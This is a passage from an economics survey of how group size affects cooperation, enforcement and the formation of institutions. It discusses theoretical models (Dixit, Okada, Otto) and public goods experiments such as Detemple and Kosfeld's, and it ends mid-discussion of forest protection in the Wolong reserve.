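Enforcers may also rob the people they are supposed to protect. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the threat of collapse deters this too, if people can observe robbery as easily as a failure to punish. The threat may not deter an enforcer who can take more than she would lose from the collapse.

*Economic Governance 2* (Dixit, 2007) considers enforcers who work for profit, such as a mafia boss. Suppose two traders who deal honestly earn 2 each, two who cheat each other earn 1 each, and someone who cheats an honest partner earns 3. If an enforcer punishes anyone who cheats his customers, each trader's payoff rises from 1 to 2, so his service is worth 1 to each of them.

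The enforcer can nevertheless charge up to 2. Once everybody else is a customer, a trader who refuses to pay has no protection, and the others can cheat her without fear. She does better to stop trading and earn nothing. At the highest fee, customers also earn nothing, compared with 1 each if there were no enforcer, but none of them can do better by refusing alone.

A very low fee is also risky, because the enforcer may take bribes. One customer might offer him up to 1 for permission to cheat another. He will refuse if the future fees he would lose are worth more than that. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a round, the fee must be at least 0.05 a round. People therefore need to pay an enforcer enough that he refuses bribes, but they also need a way to stop him from charging whatever he likes.

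False accusations weaken deterrence because a fine deters free riding only if free riders are more likely to pay it than contributors are. If an authority fines 10 per cent of free riders and 2 per cent of contributors, a fine of 12.5 per unit withheld is enough at any group size. If corrupt officials fine free riders and contributors at the same rate, no fine is large enough.

The damage can spread to informal enforcement. *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts* (Jackson and Xing, 2019) describes how people who cheat in the market may pay a fine and also lose the help of neighbours who learn of their conviction. This lets courts deter cheating at a lower cost. But if courts convict too many innocent people, neighbours stop treating a conviction as evidence of guilt. A small increase in corruption can then make the law suddenly less effective.

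### Enforcement without officials

Communities can sometimes avoid these dangers by punishing cheats themselves, but their members need a reason to do so. Otto's 2026 article *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* explains how gossip and revenge can sustain themselves. In its model, some people always cheat, and nobody can identify them by sight. Gossip is public, so anyone who refuses to pass on news about cheats looks like a cheat and loses future partners.

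Revenge works in a similar way where people believe that a victim loses her honour unless she retaliates. If she doesn't retaliate, others expect that she won't punish them either, so they cheat her in future. Without that belief, people don't cheat a victim for letting an offence pass, and revenge that harms the avenger cannot last.

Otto finds support for these predictions in data on 128 preindustrial societies and 272 regions of modern countries. The data show that beliefs and forms of enforcement are associated, but not which caused which. The model also explains little about group size, because it measures gossip by the fraction of people who hear it and assumes that reaching a given fraction takes the same effort in any society. In practice, telling half the people in a society about a cheat is much harder when there are a million of them than when there are a hundred.

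In *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, Dixit (2003) focuses on the difficulty of spreading news. In his model, traders around a circle meet one partner in the first period and another in the second. They meet distant partners less often but gain more from trading with them. News of cheating is less likely to reach people farther from the victim. A trader stays honest in the first period if the profit from cheating is smaller than the gains from trade she expects to lose in the second.

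Everyone trades honestly if the world is small enough. As it grows, traders have more valuable future partners to lose by cheating, but those partners are less likely to hear about it. Dixit's calculations suggest that the second effect is usually stronger. Growth beyond a critical size therefore tends to shrink the distance over which people trade honestly, so that some pairs who used to be honest with each other no longer are.

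An outside authority can make everyone honest, but at a cost. The next table uses the formula in Dixit's lecture notes and sets the value of honest trade between immediate neighbours at 1. Size means the greatest distance between any two traders. The table assumes that traders stay honest without outside enforcement up to a size of 2, and that outside enforcement costs 0.4 per trader.

| Size of the trading world | Payoff with self-enforcement | Payoff with outside enforcement |
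|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.06 |
| 3 | at most 1.33 | 1.24 |
| 5 | at most 1.27 | 1.45 |
| 10 | at most 1.26 | 1.59 |

Worlds of intermediate size do worst, because they are too large to govern themselves and too small to get the full benefit of outside enforcement. A world of size 10 does better than one of size 2 here, but if outside enforcement cost 0.6 per trader, no larger world would do as well as the self-governing world of size 2.

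The transition can also be difficult because mediocre courts may weaken informal enforcement before they can replace it. Dixit's lecture notes explain that people have less to fear from losing one another's trust if they can fall back on the courts. Suppose courts in the four-player linear game could guarantee everyone 15 a round after cooperation broke down, instead of 10. The lowest δ at which grim trigger sustains full cooperation would then rise from 0.22 to 0.31, so better courts could leave moderately patient people worse off.

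## Do larger groups cooperate less in experiments without enforcement?

Enforcement would matter less if members of large groups contributed without it. Economists usually study this with the linear public goods game, in which selfish people contribute nothing at any group size. Real people typically put 30 to 50 per cent of their money into the common account in the first round and less in later rounds, so experiments can test whether people are less willing to contribute in larger groups.

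Most of these studies report the average contribution as a percentage of what people could have given, not the share of people who cooperated. An average of 20 per cent could mean that one person in five gives everything and the rest give nothing, or that everybody gives a fifth.

### Larger groups with the same private return

In 1988, Isaac and Walker compared groups of 4 and 10, with a private return of either 0.30 or 0.75. In 1994, Isaac and colleagues extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, with 1,908 students. Their laboratories were too small for such groups, so most students made one decision every few days and earned extra course credit instead of cash. Anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing.

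*Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2015) tested 364 students in groups of 2 to 8. *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) linked four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play for cash at the same time. Some of its 5,160 participants faced a private return of only 0.02.

The next table shows average contributions over ten rounds. Nosenzo and colleagues calculated the figures for the two earliest studies.

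| Private return m | Study | Average contribution at each group size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Isaac and Walker | n = 4: 50%; n = 10: 46% |
| 0.75 | Isaac and colleagues | n = 4: 43%; n = 10: 44%; n = 40: 39%; n = 100: 38% |
| 0.75 | Nosenzo and colleagues | n = 2: 72%; n = 3: 55%; n = 4: 65%; n = 8: 49% |
| 0.30 | Isaac and Walker | n = 4: 13%; n = 10: 29% |
| 0.30 | Isaac and colleagues | n = 4: 18%; n = 10: 26%; n = 40: 44%; n = 100: 40% |
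| 0.30 | Nosenzo and colleagues | n = 4: 11%; n = 8: 23% |
| 0.12 | Weimann and colleagues | n = 30: 26%; n = 40: 31% |
| 0.06 | Weimann and colleagues | n = 20: 12%; n = 30: 20%; n = 40: 19%; n = 60: 26% |
| 0.04 | Weimann and colleagues | n = 30: 10%; n = 40: 16%; n = 60: 20%; n = 100: 23% |
| 0.02 | Weimann and colleagues | n = 60: 11%; n = 100: 13% |

Larger groups generally contributed more when the private return was 0.30 or less, but they contributed about the same or less when it was 0.75.

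The results of Nosenzo and colleagues suggest why. At 0.75, first-round contributions were between 71 and 77 per cent at every group size, so larger groups had little room to contribute more. Contributions then fell faster in larger groups. At 0.30, groups of eight started at 52 per cent and groups of four at 40 per cent, and both ended close to zero.

Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) ran a similar experiment online with members of the general public, in groups of 10, 40 and 100. Weimann and colleagues report that the private return was 0.30 and that larger groups contributed slightly more. In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (2019), Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues report that contributions also fell more slowly in the larger groups and that free riding was equally common at every size.

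Zelmer's (2003) meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments also found that people contribute more in larger groups, but the effect was only weakly significant. The private return matters much more. In the German groups of 100, raising the return from 0.02 to 0.04 increased average contributions by 9 percentage points, while enlarging the group from 60 to 100 members increased them by only 2 or 3 points at either return.

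### Larger groups with the same total return

A fixed total return is a harsher test, because the personal cost of contributing rises as the group grows. Isaac and Walker found that groups of 10 with a private return of 0.30 contributed less than groups of 4 with a private return of 0.75. The total return is 3 in both cases. Later experiments allow more comparisons of this kind:

| Total return r | Study | Average contribution at each group size |
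|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Weimann and colleagues | n = 20: 12%; n = 30: 10%; n = 60: 11% |
| 2 | Weimann and colleagues | n = 8: 27%; n = 100: 13% |
| 2.4 | Weimann and colleagues | n = 40: 19%; n = 60: 20% |
| 3 | Isaac and Walker | n = 4: 50%; n = 10: 29% |
| 3 | Isaac and colleagues | n = 4: 43%; n = 10: 26% |
| 3.6 | Weimann and colleagues | n = 30: 26%; n = 60: 26% |
| 30 | Isaac and colleagues | n = 40: 39%; n = 100: 40% |

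Groups of 10 contributed about 40 per cent less than groups of 4, and groups of 100 contributed half as much as groups of 8. But among groups of 20 or more with the same total return, size made almost no difference to contributions.

Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups are just as capable of providing public goods as small ones. They point out that groups of 100 with a private return of 0.04 contributed 23 per cent, not significantly less than the 27 per cent in groups of 8 with a private return of 0.25. However, the total return was 4 in those large groups and 2 in the small ones. When the total return was 2 at both sizes, the large groups contributed significantly less.

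Pereda and colleagues recruited Spanish volunteers for one group of about 1,000 people and another of 100. About 7 per cent of those recruited never made a first decision. Every day for two weeks, each person received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The private return on each point contributed was 0.10 in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger one, so the total return to the group was about 10 in both.

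Both groups contributed nearly half their points on the first day, slightly more over the next day or two, and gradually less after that. Their averages were indistinguishable throughout. In the larger group, 9 per cent of people always gave at least 80 per cent of their points, and 13 per cent never gave more than 20 per cent. In the smaller group, the figures were 9 and 15 per cent.

With only one group of 1,000, this comparison cannot show how much groups of that size vary. Many people were also removed from the larger group because of a server failure during a holiday. First-day choices are better evidence because hundreds of people made them independently, before the failure and before they knew what anyone else had done.

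### Opposite results in two one-shot games

The effect of group size is harder to isolate in repeated games because people react to one another. Barcelo and Capraro therefore had each person make a single decision online. In their public goods game, 128 people each had 10 cents and got back half a cent for each cent they gave. People who thought they were in a group of 4 gave 39 per cent on average, and those who thought they were in a group of 40 gave 69 per cent. The share who gave nothing fell from 48 to 21 per cent, and the share who gave everything rose from 31 to 61 per cent.

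Another 153 people played the n-person prisoner's dilemma. A person who gave up 10 cents created 30 cents for the others to share. In pairs, 41 per cent cooperated, compared with 26 per cent in groups of 11.

Concern for the total benefit can explain the first result. In the public goods game, contributing 10 cents produces 20 cents in a group of 4 and 200 cents in a group of 40. The contributor loses a net 5 cents in both. Someone who cares about the group's total has far more reason to contribute in the larger group. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving up 10 cents always produces 30, so this motive would not make cooperation change with group size.

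A dislike of inequality can explain the second result. Suppose everyone else cooperates. A person who defects gains 10 cents at either group size, but she ends up 40 cents ahead of her partner in a pair and only 13 cents ahead of each of the others in a group of 11. If she dislikes being ahead, defecting will bother her less in the larger group. In the public goods game, someone who gives nothing while the others give everything is always 10 cents ahead of them, so this motive predicts no effect of group size there.

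A model by Charness and Rabin that includes both motives is consistent with both results. Barcelo and Capraro prefer a model in which people imagine everyone cooperating and then allow for the chance that somebody won't. That chance is higher in a larger group, which makes cooperation less attractive in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, the benefit of cooperation grows with the group and outweighs the higher chance that somebody won't cooperate. The model predicts the direction of both effects without adjustable parameters, but its predictions of their sizes are far off. For instance, it predicts no cooperation in prisoner's dilemma groups of 11.

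The decline in the prisoner's dilemma is less certain than the increase in the public goods game, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. However, Nosenzo and colleagues cite many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments in which larger groups also cooperated less. Most of these experiments had two to seven players, and in some the decline tapered off quickly.

### When extra cooperators add nothing

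If the benefits of cooperation grow at first and then level off, medium-sized groups might cooperate most. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, tested this online with 1,195 people, about 100 at each of 12 group sizes from 3 to 100. Cooperating cost 10 cents. Each of the first ten cooperators added 5 cents to everyone's payoff, including their own, and further cooperators added nothing.

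Cooperation was highest in groups of 15. The fitted trend rises by about 23 percentage points from groups of 3 to groups of 15, then falls by about 15 points by groups of 100. But Capraro and Barcelo placed the turning point at 15 because cooperation was highest there, and choosing it this way can make a chance peak look real. When they fitted a single quadratic curve to all the group sizes, they found no significant effect.

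Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, instead had the same people decide in groups of different sizes, from 40 down to 5. The eight sessions took place two weeks apart, and nobody learned any results until the end. Benefits stopped growing at 10 cooperators for half the participants and at 20 for the others.

In this experiment, people cooperated more in larger groups, with no sign of a peak. The odds that a person cooperated were about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of 5. It made no difference whether benefits stopped growing at 10 or 20 cooperators.

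Both studies found that cooperation rises with group size at first, so they disagree less than they seem to. In the earlier study, the downward trend is only about 4 percentage points between groups of 15 and 40. Only 107 people completed the later study, so it probably would not have detected a drop that small.

The increase in the later study is also uncertain. Everyone started with the largest group and finished with the smallest, so if people had lost interest in cooperating over the months, the result would have looked the same. About half the participants never cooperated and about a tenth always did. Among the 12 who switched exactly once, eight stopped cooperating as the groups shrank and four started.

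### Why people contribute, and why group size matters

Some contributions are probably mistakes, but confusion alone doesn't explain why people in larger groups give more, because with a fixed private return a mistaken contribution costs the same at every group size. Barcelo and Capraro also excluded anyone who could not identify the choice that would earn them the most money, and most of the rest still contributed something. In one of the 1994 experiments, a group of ten highly experienced players was still giving 19 per cent after 60 rounds.

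Conditional cooperation can explain why contributions fall over time. Many people are willing to contribute if others do, but cut back when they find that others are giving less than they are. In the experiments by Weimann and colleagues, contributions fell by 2 to 4 per cent of the endowment per round across all group sizes. But conditional cooperation does not by itself explain why first-round contributions ranged from 25 to 42 per cent, since nobody had yet seen what the others would give.

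People may also contribute early to encourage others to do the same. This does not convincingly explain giving in a group of 100, where one person barely affects the average, and it cannot explain giving in a one-shot game.

People may instead compare their own cost with the benefit to others. For each unit that the other members gain in total, a contributor gives up

(1 − m)/(m(n − 1))

Isaac and colleagues used this formula to measure how much the others must give, on average, for a contributor to break even. They found that people contribute less when this break-even level is higher. If the private return is fixed, the level falls towards zero as the group grows. If the total return r is fixed, it rises towards 1/r. When r is 3, for example, it is 0.11 in a group of 4 and 0.26 in a group of 10, and it stays below 1/3 in larger groups. This could explain why contributions fall as groups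 grow from small to medium-sized and then stop falling.

Weimann and colleagues argue that cooperation depends on how visible the gain from mutual cooperation is. They measure this by m − 1/n, the amount by which the private return exceeds the minimum needed for cooperation to benefit the group. This equals (r − 1)/n, the group's net gain from one contributed unit divided by the number of members. Groups of 20 with a private return of 0.06 and groups of 100 with a private return of 0.02 both score 0.01, and they contributed 12 and 13 per cent respectively. Weimann and colleagues compared several measures in 12 sets of regressions, and this one performed best in 8. They did not include the cost formula.

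With a fixed private return, both explanations predict that larger groups will contribute more. With a fixed total return they differ, because visibility shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Here the evidence conflicts:

| Comparison | Visibility | Cost per unit that others gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 8 and n = 100, r = 2 | 0.125 to 0.01 | 0.43 to 0.49 | Contributions halved |
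| n = 100 and n = 1,000, r = 10 | 0.09 to 0.009 | 0.09 to 0.10 | No difference |

The first comparison favours visibility, since the cost formula barely changes, but the second favours the cost formula. If the curve Weimann and colleagues fitted to their data also applied to the Spanish experiment, contributions would have averaged about 29 per cent in the group of 100 and 13 per cent in the group of 1,000.

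The one-shot prisoner's dilemma also suggests that the cost formula is not a complete explanation. At both group sizes, a cooperator gives up a third of a cent for each cent others gain, but cooperation fell in the larger group. Visibility or a dislike of inequality could explain the drop.

### Does the share of cooperators vanish?

These experiments are evidence against the claim that people stop contributing simply because a group is large. Contributions usually rise with group size when the private return is low and fixed. When the total return is fixed, contributions fall at first but show no sign of approaching zero as groups grow from 20 to 1,000 people.

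Repetition reduces contributions far more than group size does. In the groups of 100 with a private return of 0.02, average contributions fell from 32 per cent in the first round to 4 per cent in the tenth. Nosenzo and colleagues found that average contributions ended at 0.3 per cent in groups of just four with a private return of 0.30. Even when the average is low, many members can still be contributing small amounts. Isaac and colleagues describe two groups of 100 in which more than 60 per cent of members still gave something in the last round.

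The linear-game experiments do not test the limits that Andreoni and Okada derived. In Andreoni's model, people stop giving because others already provide enough, and in Okada's, people stay out because an agreement may succeed without them. Neither reason applies in the linear game, where an extra unit is worth the same however much others have given. The volunteer's dilemma experiments are closer to those models, and the share who volunteered stayed well above zero there too.

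These results are all difficult to extend to millions of people. An experiment with a million people and a private return of 0.30 would have to pay each of them 300,000 euros if everyone contributed one euro. A total return of 10 would keep the payments small, but a person who contributed a euro would get back a thousandth of a cent. Nobody knows whether people would respond to such a small return as they do to a private return of 0.01.

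A slow decline could also have gone unnoticed. If contributions per person fell by a tenth with each tenfold increase in group size, a single comparison between groups of 100 and 1,000 might well not reveal it. Even then, each person in a group of a million would contribute about 73 per cent as much as each person in a group of 1,000.

People in these experiments also know the size of their group and how much each contribution returns, and in repeated games they usually see the average contribution after every round. Members of large groups outside the laboratory may know none of this. Pereda and colleagues found that such information can strongly affect how much individuals give. In two further groups of about 100, they told people how many members had given each amount, but not the average. By the sixth day, most people in these groups gave either everything or nothing, whereas contributions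 in the original groups of 100 and 1,000 clustered around the average.

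## Do larger groups in experiments succeed in setting up enforcement?

Contributions in the linear game usually fall from round to round, so a group has good reason to set up an institution that makes its members contribute. In theory, people may stay out because they expect others to set it up without them. Experiments can test whether people do stay out, and whether the problem gets worse as groups grow.

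### Groups of four

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested a version of Okada's game. Groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds, and each round had three stages:

1. Each person decides whether she is willing to commit herself to contributing everything she has.
2. Those who are willing learn how many of them there are, and then vote. The agreement takes effect only if they all vote for it.
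3. The members' points go into the common account automatically, and everyone else contributes as much or as little as she likes.

Each person started the round with 20 points, and the members of an agreement shared a fee of 2 points. An agreement benefited its members if it had at least three of them in groups where the private return was 0.4, or at least two in groups where it was 0.65. If people care only about money and don't make empty threats, exactly that minimum number should join.

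Most agreements included all four people, 83 per cent of them at the lower return and 68 per cent at the higher one. At least one person offered to commit in almost every round, and these attempts led to an agreement 43 per cent of the time at the lower return and 61 per cent at the higher one.

Smaller agreements were rarer because people voted them down. At the lower return, each member of a three-person agreement would have earned about 23 points and the outsider 44, compared with 20 each if nobody contributed. Members approved only 23 per cent of these agreements. At the higher return, they would have earned 38 and the outsider 59, and they approved 37 per cent. When all four people were willing to join, they approved 69 per cent of agreements at the lower return and 91 per cent at the higher. Many people apparently dislike earning less than a free rider, and are more willing to vote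 an agreement down when they give up 3 points by doing so than when they give up 18.

The option to form an institution raised contributions most where people would otherwise have given little. At the lower return, contributions averaged 10.6 points with the option and 5.0 without it. At the higher return, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In another version of the experiment, members could still withhold their points but paid a fine if they did. People learned more slowly, but the results were otherwise similar, so the findings probably apply to sanctions as well as to automatic commitments.

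### Groups of eight and twelve

Detemple and Kosfeld ran the same kind of experiment online with 308 students, in groups of 4, 8 and 12. As in the earlier example, each person had 10 points, members of an agreement paid a fee of 1 each, and each point contributed returned 2.4 points in total to the group. A member's earnings therefore depend on the fraction of the group that joins, not on the group's size. Each member earns 11 points if half the group joins, 17 if three-quarters join, and 23 if everyone does. An outsider who contributes nothing earns 11 more than a member.

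| | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Rounds with an agreement | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |
| Average when an agreement took effect | 9.16 | 9.24 | 8.65 |
| Average after an attempt failed | 3.70 | 2.15 | 1.60 |

Groups of 8 and 12 reached agreements significantly less often than groups of 4, while the difference between groups of 8 and 12 could be due to chance. Practice helped only a little. In the last ten rounds, groups of 4, 8 and 12 reached agreements 43, 17 and 15 per cent of the time, respectively.

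Groups of 12 contributed less than groups of 4, and roughly half of the gap arises because the larger groups reached fewer agreements. The rest arises because people in larger groups gave less after an attempt to agree failed, which fits earlier experiments with a fixed total return.

Detemple and Kosfeld did not test groups without the option to form an institution, so the experiment cannot show whether the option helped larger groups. The average of 24 per cent in groups of 12 is not far above the 19 to 20 per cent that Weimann and colleagues found in groups of 40 and 60 with the same total return and no such option.

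The design also leaves one incentive that changes with group size, because a person who joins unnecessarily loses 5 points in a group of four and 9 in a group of 12. The published instructions give the private return in groups of 12 as 0.15, but a total return of 2.4 implies 0.2. This is probably a misprint, and it doesn't affect the results for groups of eight.

Larger groups failed both because they rarely got everyone to join and because they rejected agreements that left a few people out:

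| Who was willing to commit | | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Share of attempts | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| | Approved | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| At least three-quarters, but not everyone | Share of attempts | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| | Approved | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Less than three-quarters | Share of attempts | 36% | 56% | 55% |
| | Approved | 18% | 2% | 8% |

The two causes matter about equally in groups of 12. If those groups had approved each kind of agreement as often as groups of four did, they would have reached agreement in about 30 per cent of attempts instead of 11. If they had voted as they did, but everyone had joined as often as in groups of four and the other attempts had also been divided as in those groups, the figure would have been about 29 per cent. The second estimate is less certain because there were only five attempts in which everyone in a group of 12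 was willing to commit.

### One objector is enough

Some agreements covered at least three-quarters of the group but not everyone. About 20 per cent of the people who voted on such agreements always rejected them. These people nearly always voted in favour when everyone had joined, so they were not opposed to commitment itself. Their share did not differ significantly between group sizes.

Under a unanimity rule, however, one such objector can block an agreement, and larger groups are more likely to contain one. If one person in five objects, the chance of finding at least one objector among s people is 1 − 0.8^s. For agreements that leave out just one person, the next table compares the chance given by this formula with the share of groups that contained an objector.

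| n | People who join (s) | Predicted chance of an objector | Groups with an objector | Votes in favour | Agreements approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 49% | 42% | 76% | 44% |
| 8 | 7 | 79% | 77% | 70% | 12% |
| 12 | 11 | 91% | 90% | 90% | 28% |

The prediction is close, but the comparison is rough because the observed figures count every objector in the group, while an objector can block an agreement only in rounds when she joins.

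The last two columns show that tolerance helps little when everyone has to agree. When 11 people out of 12 joined, they voted in favour 90 per cent of the time. If they had voted independently, all 11 would have agreed 31 per cent of the time, close to the observed 28 per cent. For 99 people to have an even chance of agreeing, each would have to vote in favour 99.3 per cent of the time.

A veto could still be useful if it persuaded the outsiders to join. After a failed vote of this kind, an outsider joined in the next round 45 per cent of the time in groups of 4, but only 28 per cent of the time in groups of 8 and 12. Detemple and Kosfeld suggest that people may feel less social pressure in larger groups, or find it easier to excuse themselves. The outsiders had not overestimated how many others would join. In the larger groups they usually underestimated the number, but learning the true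 figure did not persuade them to join.

Detemple and Kosfeld attribute the shortage of full coalitions to these outsiders, but the people who had already joined also contributed to it. Between 86 and 92 per cent of them volunteered again after a failed vote. Suppose everyone decides independently. Then 11 people who each return with a probability of 92 per cent will all return only 40 per cent of the time. If a vote fails with one person outside, the whole group will be willing in the next round about 29 per cent of the time in a group of four and 11 per cent in a group of 12. If three of the 12 were outside, the figure is about 1 per cent.

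Because groups stayed together for 20 rounds, a selfish person might veto an agreement in the hope of a better one. In a group of four, if one of three people vetoes their agreement, each of them loses up to 7 points but would gain 6 in every later round if the fourth joined, so a veto can be worthwhile early on. In a group of 12, vetoing an agreement among 11 means losing up to 11 points to gain 2 a round, and it will probably fail to bring in the twelfth person. Since objectors were about as common in the larger groups, most of them were probably not using this tactic.

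A dislike of earning less than others is a more plausible motive, but not a full explanation. In the model that Detemple and Kosfeld use, only someone with an extreme dislike of inequality would reject an agreement that leaves a single free rider in a group of 12. Some people may refuse to contribute under an agreement that exempts anyone.

### How the results compare with the theory

The larger groups reached fewer agreements, as Okada predicted in 1993. Okada's explanation was that each person would be less likely to join, but a shortage of volunteers was not the main reason. At least one person offered to commit in 96 per cent of rounds in groups of four, 99 per cent in groups of eight and every round in groups of 12.

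That fact alone is weak evidence against Okada. In the symmetric equilibrium for the group of 12, each person joins with a probability of only 9 per cent, and at least one of them still joins 68 per cent of the time. The share of people who offered to join is more informative. An earlier version of the study, Detemple and Kosfeld (2023), *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation*, gives the average for rounds in which anybody did:

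| n | Predicted probability of joining | Observed share who offered to join | Predicted chance of an agreement | Observed rounds with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 72% | 12% | 39% |
| 8 | 10% | 64% | 0.6% | 15% |
| 12 | 9% | 69% | 0.04% | 11% |

People were far more willing to join than the symmetric equilibrium implies, and their willingness did not clearly fall as groups grew. The experiment therefore supports Okada's conclusion that larger groups find it harder to create an institution, but not his explanation. It also tested only three group sizes, none above 12, so it gives little evidence about much larger groups. An offer to join also meant less here than in the theory, where self-interested people approve any agreement that benefits them. The objectors who joined were willing to be bound only if everybody else was.

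Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's voluntary bargaining game in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*. The outcomes were not fully efficient, but voluntary participation did less harm than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly with more players.

The two experiments may not conflict, because larger groups can beat the theoretical prediction by a wider margin than small groups and still do worse than them. Hong and Lim compare behaviour with the outcome that theory predicts, which gets worse as groups grow. By that standard, Detemple and Kosfeld's larger groups also did well. Their groups of four reached agreement about three times as often as the symmetric equilibrium predicts, and their groups of 12 reached it hundreds of times as often as predicted.

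Hong and Lim also let people talk before deciding whether to take part, and found little evidence that this helped them coordinate on the efficient outcome. This weakens the argument that groups can avoid Okada's result by agreeing in advance on who will join. But nonbinding talk is a weaker way to coordinate than a lottery whose result everyone can see.

Experiments also give little support to the simplest treaty models' prediction that agreements shrink as the public good becomes more valuable. *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* found that coalitions grew instead. Kosfeld and colleagues found that agreements averaged 3.5 members at the higher return and 3.8 at the lower one, but the difference was not significant.

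Detemple and Kosfeld report that Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that letting coalitions choose their own minimum contribution worked no better in groups of ten than requiring full contributions, even though asking less of members might attract more of them. Letting those who join decide by majority vote instead of unanimously would stop a single objector from vetoing an agreement. But people might be less willing to join if they could no longer block an agreement they disliked.

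### Punishment in larger groups

Peer punishment avoids these problems because individuals can punish without others' approval. Its cost per person also need not rise much as groups grow. Suppose everyone has 20 tokens, each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens split equally among the group, and a punisher can pay 1 token to take 3 from a free rider. A person gains 12 tokens by free riding in a group of four and 19.2 in a group of 40. If a quarter of the group free rides, each contributor must spend about 1.3 tokens to cancel the free riders' gains in the group of four, and 2.1 in the group of 40.

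The harder part is identifying the free riders and making sure that somebody punishes each of them. Carpenter (2007), in *Punishing free-riders*, found that large groups contributed no less than small ones, because their members punished almost as much. But contributions fell when people found it harder to monitor one another.

How well peer punishment works in larger groups also depends on which return stays fixed as the group grows. In repeated games with groups of 4 and 40, punishment remains effective in the larger groups if the private return is fixed, because people spend more on it per head. If the total return is fixed instead, punishment loses much, but not all, of its effect.

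Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, studied people making a single decision online. Their first experiment, which had no punishment, placed 820 Americans in groups of 4, 20 or 40 and gave each person 20 tokens, which could earn them a chance of a 2-dollar bonus. When each contributed token returned a total of 1.6 tokens to the group, whatever its size, people contributed on average 68 per cent of their tokens in groups of 4, 55 per cent in groups of 20 and 64 per cent in groups of 40. When each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to the contributor, whatever the group's size, people contributed 70 per cent in groups of 20 and 66 per cent in groups of 40. Only the drop to 55 per cent was statistically significant.

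In the second experiment, 1,132 people chose to contribute either all 20 tokens or none. The total return was always 1.6. One third decided anonymously. Another third knew that others might see their choice and could then punish them, paying 1 token for every 3 removed. The rest knew that others might see their choice before picking partners for a second, profitable task.

Wu and colleagues conclude that punishment and reputation promote cooperation regardless of group size, because they found no statistically significant interaction between group size and either of them. The cooperation rates implied by their regression suggest more caution:

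| n | Anonymous | With punishment | With reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 63% | 71% | 75% |
| 40 | 66% | 73% | 83% |

The possibility of punishment raised cooperation by about 18 percentage points in groups of four, but by only 7 or 8 in groups of 20 and 40. The weaker effect in larger groups could be due to chance (p = 0.11 for groups of 20 and p = 0.08 for groups of 40), but the experiment does not establish that punishment works equally well at every size. Reputation seems to have kept more of its effect, at least in groups of 40.

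People in this experiment responded to the prospect of punishment before anyone could punish them. In a repeated game, they would learn whether others actually punished. The high overall rate of cooperation, 73 per cent, may also reflect who completed the study. Wu and colleagues suspect that less cooperative people may have been more likely to drop out of the larger groups, which would hide some of the effect of size.

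### Choosing to live under sanctions

In many other experiments, people choose their own rules, but those who reject sanctions cannot benefit when others accept them. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let participants move between a community that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Most participants chose the community without sanctions at first, but almost all eventually chose the one with them. Each community kept its own public good, so only people who accepted sanctions could benefit from the contributions that sanctions encouraged.

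Groups can also vote on whether to have sanctions that bind everyone. Kosfeld and colleagues point out that this kind of design, used in the early experiments on choosing institutions, essentially removes the second-order free-rider problem. Such experiments can show whether people want sanctions when everyone will face them, but not whether people would join a voluntary agreement that also benefits outsiders.

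*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2020) surveys this literature, most of it from after 2000. Detemple and Kosfeld read the survey as showing that the chance to form an institution increases cooperation when the institution covers everyone or almost everyone. But most of that evidence comes from groups of about four. Some experiments use larger groups, but Detemple and Kosfeld know of no earlier one that deliberately varied group size to see how it affects the formation of institutions. Hong and Lim had already compared different numbers of players in a bargaining game, so the direct evidence on voluntary agreements comes from very few experiments.

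## What do villages, treaties, unions and online projects show?

Detemple and Kosfeld controlled the size of their groups, which never had more than twelve people. Villages, unions and treaties can be far larger and last for decades. But their size usually varies with other things, such as how much land people share or how well they already work together, so field studies can seldom isolate its effect.

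### Forests and irrigation canals

Forests, fisheries and irrigation canals are common-pool resources, meaning many people can use them, but whatever one person takes leaves less for the rest. Protecting such a resource, for instance by hiring a forest guard, is a public good for its users.

Agrawal and Goyal (2001), in *Group Size and Collective Action*, compared 28 village forest councils in the Kumaon region of the Indian Himalayas. Middle-sized councils were the most successful at paying for guards, which they attribute partly to the fact that a village cannot hire a fraction of a guard. If a guard costs 1,200 rupees a year, for example, each household pays 60 in a village of 20 households but only 12 in a village of 100. Guards also cannot keep everybody out, which becomes a bigger problem as the number of users grows. Village size was not randomly assigned, however, so differences in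 wealth or in the forests may explain the pattern instead.

The Wolong nature reserve in Sichuan, China, provides a better test. Its administration pays about 1,100 rural households to watch for illegal logging. It assigned each parcel of forest to between 1 and 16 households, who could not choose their parcel or their partners. If inspectors find illegal logging, every household in the group loses the same amount of pay, unless the group has reported the culprits.

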